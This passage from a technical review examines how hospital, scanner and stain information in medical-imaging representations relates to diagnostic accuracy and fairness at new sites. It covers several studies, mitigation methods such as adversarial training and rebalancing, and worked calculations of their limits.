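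DINOv2-B had the lowest centre score but was also the worst at recognising tumours. Anyone who chose an encoder by site score alone would pick it, even though CONCHv1.5 had almost the same centre score and was five points better on tumours. An encoder can have a low site score because it captures less detail of any kind.

The paper also reports on heads trained on deliberately biased data, but that experiment tests only resistance to a planted shortcut, and other things can go wrong at a new hospital. Correcting the data afterwards has not solved the problem either. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, PathoROB's developers combined stain normalisation with a correction of the representations, and performance still dropped across medical centres.

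Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, compared site information with diagnostic accuracy directly. They tested eight encoders on 621 slides of six types of skin tumour from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used scanners from different manufacturers. For each encoder, they averaged the patch vectors of every slide and compressed the result to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar slides close together. They then calculated how strongly the slides clustered by hospital. If a slide's average distance is a to slides from its own hospital and b to slides from the other, its silhouette score is

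(b − a) / max(a, b).

The average is near 0 when the hospitals overlap and near 1 when they form separate clusters. The encoders' averages ranged from 0.03 (KEEP) to 0.69 (PLIP).

The team used two kinds of slide classifier. One learns how much weight to give each patch, and the other picks the tumour type whose average vector is most similar to the slide's. Across the eight encoders, balanced accuracy was lower where clustering by hospital was stronger. Clustering accounted for 35% of the variation in accuracy with the first classifier and 43% with the second, but with so few encoders, neither relationship is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13 and 0.08). Much of the pattern also depends on PLIP, the encoder with the strongest clustering and the lowest accuracy. Without PLIP, the percentages fall to about 9% and 26%.

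The type of classifier mattered a lot. The encoder GPFM clustered strongly by hospital (0.62) and reached only 62% accuracy with the similarity classifier, but it reached 81% with the one that learns weights, about the same as KEEP, the encoder with the weakest clustering. The study can't show what would happen at a third hospital, because the training and test sets each included slides from both hospitals.

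### Chest X-ray networks at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the task, the training method and its settings. They tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They also probed the networks for age, sex, race, and the combination of sex and race. These are characteristics of patients rather than sites, but we can still ask whether networks with lower probe scores work better on data from elsewhere.

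They measured unfairness as the difference in error rate between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. The error rate was how often the network missed the disease or, for the label "no finding", how often it called a sick patient healthy. On the Boston data, networks that encoded a characteristic more strongly had larger gaps. The five correlations they report range from 0.59 (collapsed lung and sex) to 0.82 ("no finding" and age). Judging by the p-values, each correlation uses only about 24 to 34 of the networks.

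Networks with a small gap in Boston did not reliably have a small gap elsewhere. For effusion and age, the correlation between the two gaps was 0.98 across roughly 50 networks. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50 across roughly 30 networks, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and characteristic, 5 had a negative correlation and another 3 had a positive correlation below 0.5. Overall AUROC in Boston predicted overall AUROC in the other collections much better, with a high correlation in every combination.

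The team then asked how a developer with only the Boston data should choose a network. They compared eight selection rules among networks whose overall AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary one, using 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic. On average, choosing the network whose representation was worst at predicting the characteristic led to smaller gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial training, which uses a reversed gradient to remove the characteristic, gave the smallest average gap.

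One possible explanation is that two errors can cancel at the hospital where a network was trained but not at a new one. Suppose a network misses disease in older patients because their X-rays are harder to read, but also raises its disease score for older patients. Its sensitivity may be equal across ages at the training hospital and unequal at a hospital where older patients' X-rays are clearer. If a network stores little information about age, its errors are less able to cancel in this way.

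The p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the evidence for the selection rule. A rank test on two sets of 42 values can't produce a p-value that small, so the study evidently treated the 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. The 42 combinations aren't independent either, since they come from only five outside datasets. Moreover, the rule concerns fairness, and AUROC at the training site was the better guide to overall accuracy at new hospitals in this study.

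Yang and colleagues also show that a gap in error rates between groups can first appear at a new hospital. They trained a network on CheXpert, from California, to predict "no finding", and tested it on the Boston data. On the California data, it wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy about equally often. In Boston, this error became 0.8 percentage points more common for men and 3.9 points more common for women. No measurement at the first hospital could have revealed this gap, because it came from the move affecting the two groups differently.

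### Training a network to lower the score

Comparing existing models can't show whether removing nuisance information helps, because the models differ in many other ways. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks of the same design using different methods. One task was to detect effusion on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance variable. Another was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, on eye scans, where they had filtered some images to imitate an effect of the equipment. In the training data, the nuisance variable matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases.

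The methods work as follows:

- **Rebalancing** repeats images with rare combinations of diagnosis and nuisance until the two are no longer correlated.
- **Adversarial training** reverses the gradient from a classifier that predicts the nuisance.
- **Latent-space splitting** divides the representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the nuisance, and penalises dependence between the parts. The team tried three penalties, based on distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy.

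The hardest test reversed the correlation, so 95% of the images had combinations rare in training. The table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour probe predicted the nuisance from the part of the representation used for diagnosis (50% is chance), and the diagnostic AUROC in the reversed test.

| Training method | Sex probe | Effusion AUROC | Filter probe | Drusen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
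| Ordinary | 85% | 0.46 | 84% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 67% | 0.84 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 69% | 0.64 | 76% | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 61% | 0.72 | 65% | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 0.49 | 77% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 54% | 0.85 | 55% | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 52% | 0.85 | 53% | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 60% | 0.77 | 96% | 0.93 |

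Across all ten methods, lower probe scores generally went with better diagnosis, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 for the X-rays and −0.7 for the eye scans. But there are large exceptions. Rebalancing and adversarial training left almost the same amount of information about sex, yet their AUROCs for effusion were 0.84 and 0.64. On the eye scans, the last method in the table made the filter easier to detect than ordinary training did, but still raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93.

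Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy separated the two parts poorly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler problem is that the penalty, as they define it, doesn't require the parts to be independent. It is zero whenever the two parts have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other.

The benefit depended on how strong the correlation was in training. On the eye scans, the methods began to beat ordinary training in the reversed test only when nuisance and diagnosis agreed in about 90% to 93% of training cases. At 98% agreement, the best methods gained 40 to 50 percentage points. On a third dataset, handwritten digits with thick or thin strokes, the methods brought no substantial gain at up to 85% agreement. For effusion and sex, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, while adversarial training without rebalancing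 became less effective above 90%.

The reversed tests are a good way to detect reliance on a known nuisance, but they aren't tests at new hospitals, because the images came from the same collections as the training data. The networks also had only two numbers in which to represent the diagnosis, far fewer than a foundation model provides.

### Why removing site can remove the disease

The earlier example with prevalences of 30% and 2% showed that predictions can't be both independent of site and fully accurate when the disease is more common at one hospital than at another. The conflict is more severe when the prevalences are further apart, such as 80% at hospital A and 20% at hospital B. An independent model flags the same share of patients, r, at both. At each hospital, r minus the prevalence equals the share of false positives minus the share of missed cases, so the error rate is at least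 the size of that difference. The two error rates therefore add up to at least

|r − 0.8| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

If the hospitals have equally many patients, average accuracy can't exceed 70%, however good the images are. A model that flags exactly half of the patients at each hospital can reach this limit. Out of every 100 patients at A, it finds 50 of the 80 who are sick and misses the other 30. Out of every 100 at B, it finds all 20 who are sick but also flags 30 healthy people. A rule that ignores the images and calls everyone at A sick and everyone at B healthy is right 80% of the time.

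When the hospitals differ in size, the average error rate is at least 0.6 times the smaller hospital's share of the patients. If hospital B supplies 10% of the patients, the minimum is 6%. That average may look acceptable even though most of the errors occur at B.

The same conflict arises during adversarial training. Suppose the encoder's loss is the disease loss minus λ times the site loss, and consider two possible representations for equally large hospitals. One contains a perfect diagnosis and nothing else. Its disease loss is 0 bits, and its site loss is 0.72 bits, because the diagnosis reveals the hospital 80% of the time. The other contains nothing, so both losses are 1 bit. The totals are

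−0.72λ for the perfect diagnosis and 1 − λ for the empty representation.

The empty representation has the lower total once λ exceeds about 3.6. Neither representation contains information about the scanner, so in this case the training removes information about the disease.

In Müller and Berens's experiments, where nuisance and diagnosis agreed in 95% of the training images, predictions fully independent of the nuisance could be at most 55% accurate on those images. Rebalancing removes this limit by making the disease equally common in both nuisance groups. That may be why the distance-correlation penalty reached an effusion AUROC of 0.85 with rebalancing but only 0.49 without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information penalty reached 0.85 without rebalancing.

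Harmonisation, which adjusts data from different sites to make them more alike, has the same weakness. Suppose one number in the representation averages 1 in patients and −1 in healthy people at two hospitals, A and B, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0 is then right 84% of the time. The overall average is 0.6 at A and −0.6 at B, only because a larger share of people at A have the disease. A correction such as ComBat that sets both averages to 0 subtracts 0.6 from everyone's value at A and adds 0.6 at B, and accuracy falls to 71%. ComBat can preserve differences linked to a recorded diagnosis, but new patients don't have one yet. This may partly explain why ComBat lowered the summary score in most of the combinations that Carretero and colleagues tested.

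### Independence within each diagnosis

Removing site information doesn't conflict with keeping the diagnosis if the representation only has to be independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. One way to do this is to give the site classifier the diagnosis as an input during adversarial training. If the prevalences at the two hospitals are 80% and 20%, the classifier's loss is then 0.72 bits whether the representation encodes the diagnosis perfectly or contains no information, so deleting the diagnosis doesn't raise the loss.

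This is the better aim when the difference in prevalence is real and a case of the disease should have the same chance of detection at either hospital. A positive result is still more likely to be correct where the disease is more common. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, positive results are correct 97% of the time at A but only 69% at B, so each hospital needs its own estimate of the probability of disease. Yang and colleagues found a related trade-off for "no finding", where networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies.

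Making a model's features independent of site within each diagnosis can still remove useful information. If site A's patients are more severely ill than site B's, the training may suppress signs of severity. This approach also doesn't guarantee better results in practice. Yang and colleagues tried adversarial training that takes the diagnosis into account, but the ordinary version had the smallest average gap outside Boston.

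Images of the same tissue under different conditions avoid both problems, because the disease and its severity don't change. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses such images to adapt existing pathology encoders. Its dataset contains the same 46 types of tissue with every combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. During training, the encoder has to match an image to another image of the same place in the tissue, made with a different combination of stain and scanner. All the candidate images share one stain and one scanner, so the encoder can't use either to find the match.

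The researchers held two scanners and three staining protocols out of training, then tested whether the encoders could pick the matching image out of 256 candidates when at least one scanner or stain was unfamiliar. The success rate across scanners rose from 75–98% to at least 99% for all seven encoders. Across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The test used the same tissue locations as training, so only the conditions were new.

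The adapted encoders also had a higher average AUROC on 38 slide classification tasks. This is better evidence than a lower site score alone, but the average doesn't measure how much accuracy the encoders lose at unfamiliar hospitals. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, worsened for several encoders. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports similar benefits for ten encoders, whose average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 with no observed trade-off. Others can't yet replicate that result because, as of September 2026, the preprint did not describe its training method.

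### Failures at new sites without a shortcut

A model that has learned no shortcut can still fail at a new hospital. The images may be blurred or noisy, or the disease may look different there because of the equipment or the patients. Tissue sections may also differ in thickness between laboratories, as the review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (2026) notes.

The cause can't be determined from the test score alone, as an invented example shows. At the training hospitals, a network's scores average 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1, and it flags everyone who scores above 0. The first four rows describe this network. The last row describes a second network, which adds 1.6 points for one scanner and subtracts 1.6 for another. It is tested where both scanners are equally common among patients and healthy people.

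| Situation | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| Noisier images (standard deviation of 2) | 0.76 | 69% | 31% |
| Fainter signs of disease (patients average 0) | 0.76 | 50% | 16% |
| All scores lower by 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 2% |
| Scanner shortcut | 0.76 | 63% | 37% |

Noise, faint signs of disease and a shortcut all give an AUROC of 0.76. They need different remedies, such as better image quality, training examples from the new equipment, or training data in which scanner and diagnosis are unrelated. Removing site information would help only with the shortcut.

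When all scores shift together, the AUROC doesn't change, but the network misses half of the patients. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled study with a similar result on real slides. Scanning the same slides on different scanners changed the calibration of predictions, while the AUROC stayed largely stable. A test at a new hospital should therefore report the AUROC along with the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold that doctors will use.

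### What a held-out hospital can show

A site probe can't replace testing at a held-out hospital, which measures the drop in performance that matters for deployment, including any drop from causes nobody thought of. But hospitals usually differ in several ways, so the size of the drop doesn't identify its cause.

To find out why a model loses accuracy at a new site, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, note that evaluations rarely attribute a change in performance to specific, measurable stain properties. Their protocol simulates staining differences of known size on the same slides. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, similarly tested twelve pathology foundation models under eleven kinds of realistic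 image disturbance. If a model loses as much accuracy under simulated blur as it does at a new hospital with equally blurred images, blur may explain the loss without a shortcut.

Physical experiments avoid the risk that a simulation is unrealistic. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* (2026) varied how soft tissue tumours were stained and scanned, and tested seven models. Several foundation models were fairly robust, especially when their training data included a few slides with varied stains. Those slides could have helped by teaching the models how the same disease looks under another stain, whether or not the models had used a shortcut before.

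The number of held-out hospitals also limits the conclusion. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by an average of 5 percentage points at five new hospitals, and the losses have a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average loss at hospitals of this kind runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 11. Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would make each hospital's figure more precise but would not remove the real variation between hospitals. Comparing an encoder that has a low site score with one that has a high score therefore requires testing both encoders at each of many hospitals.
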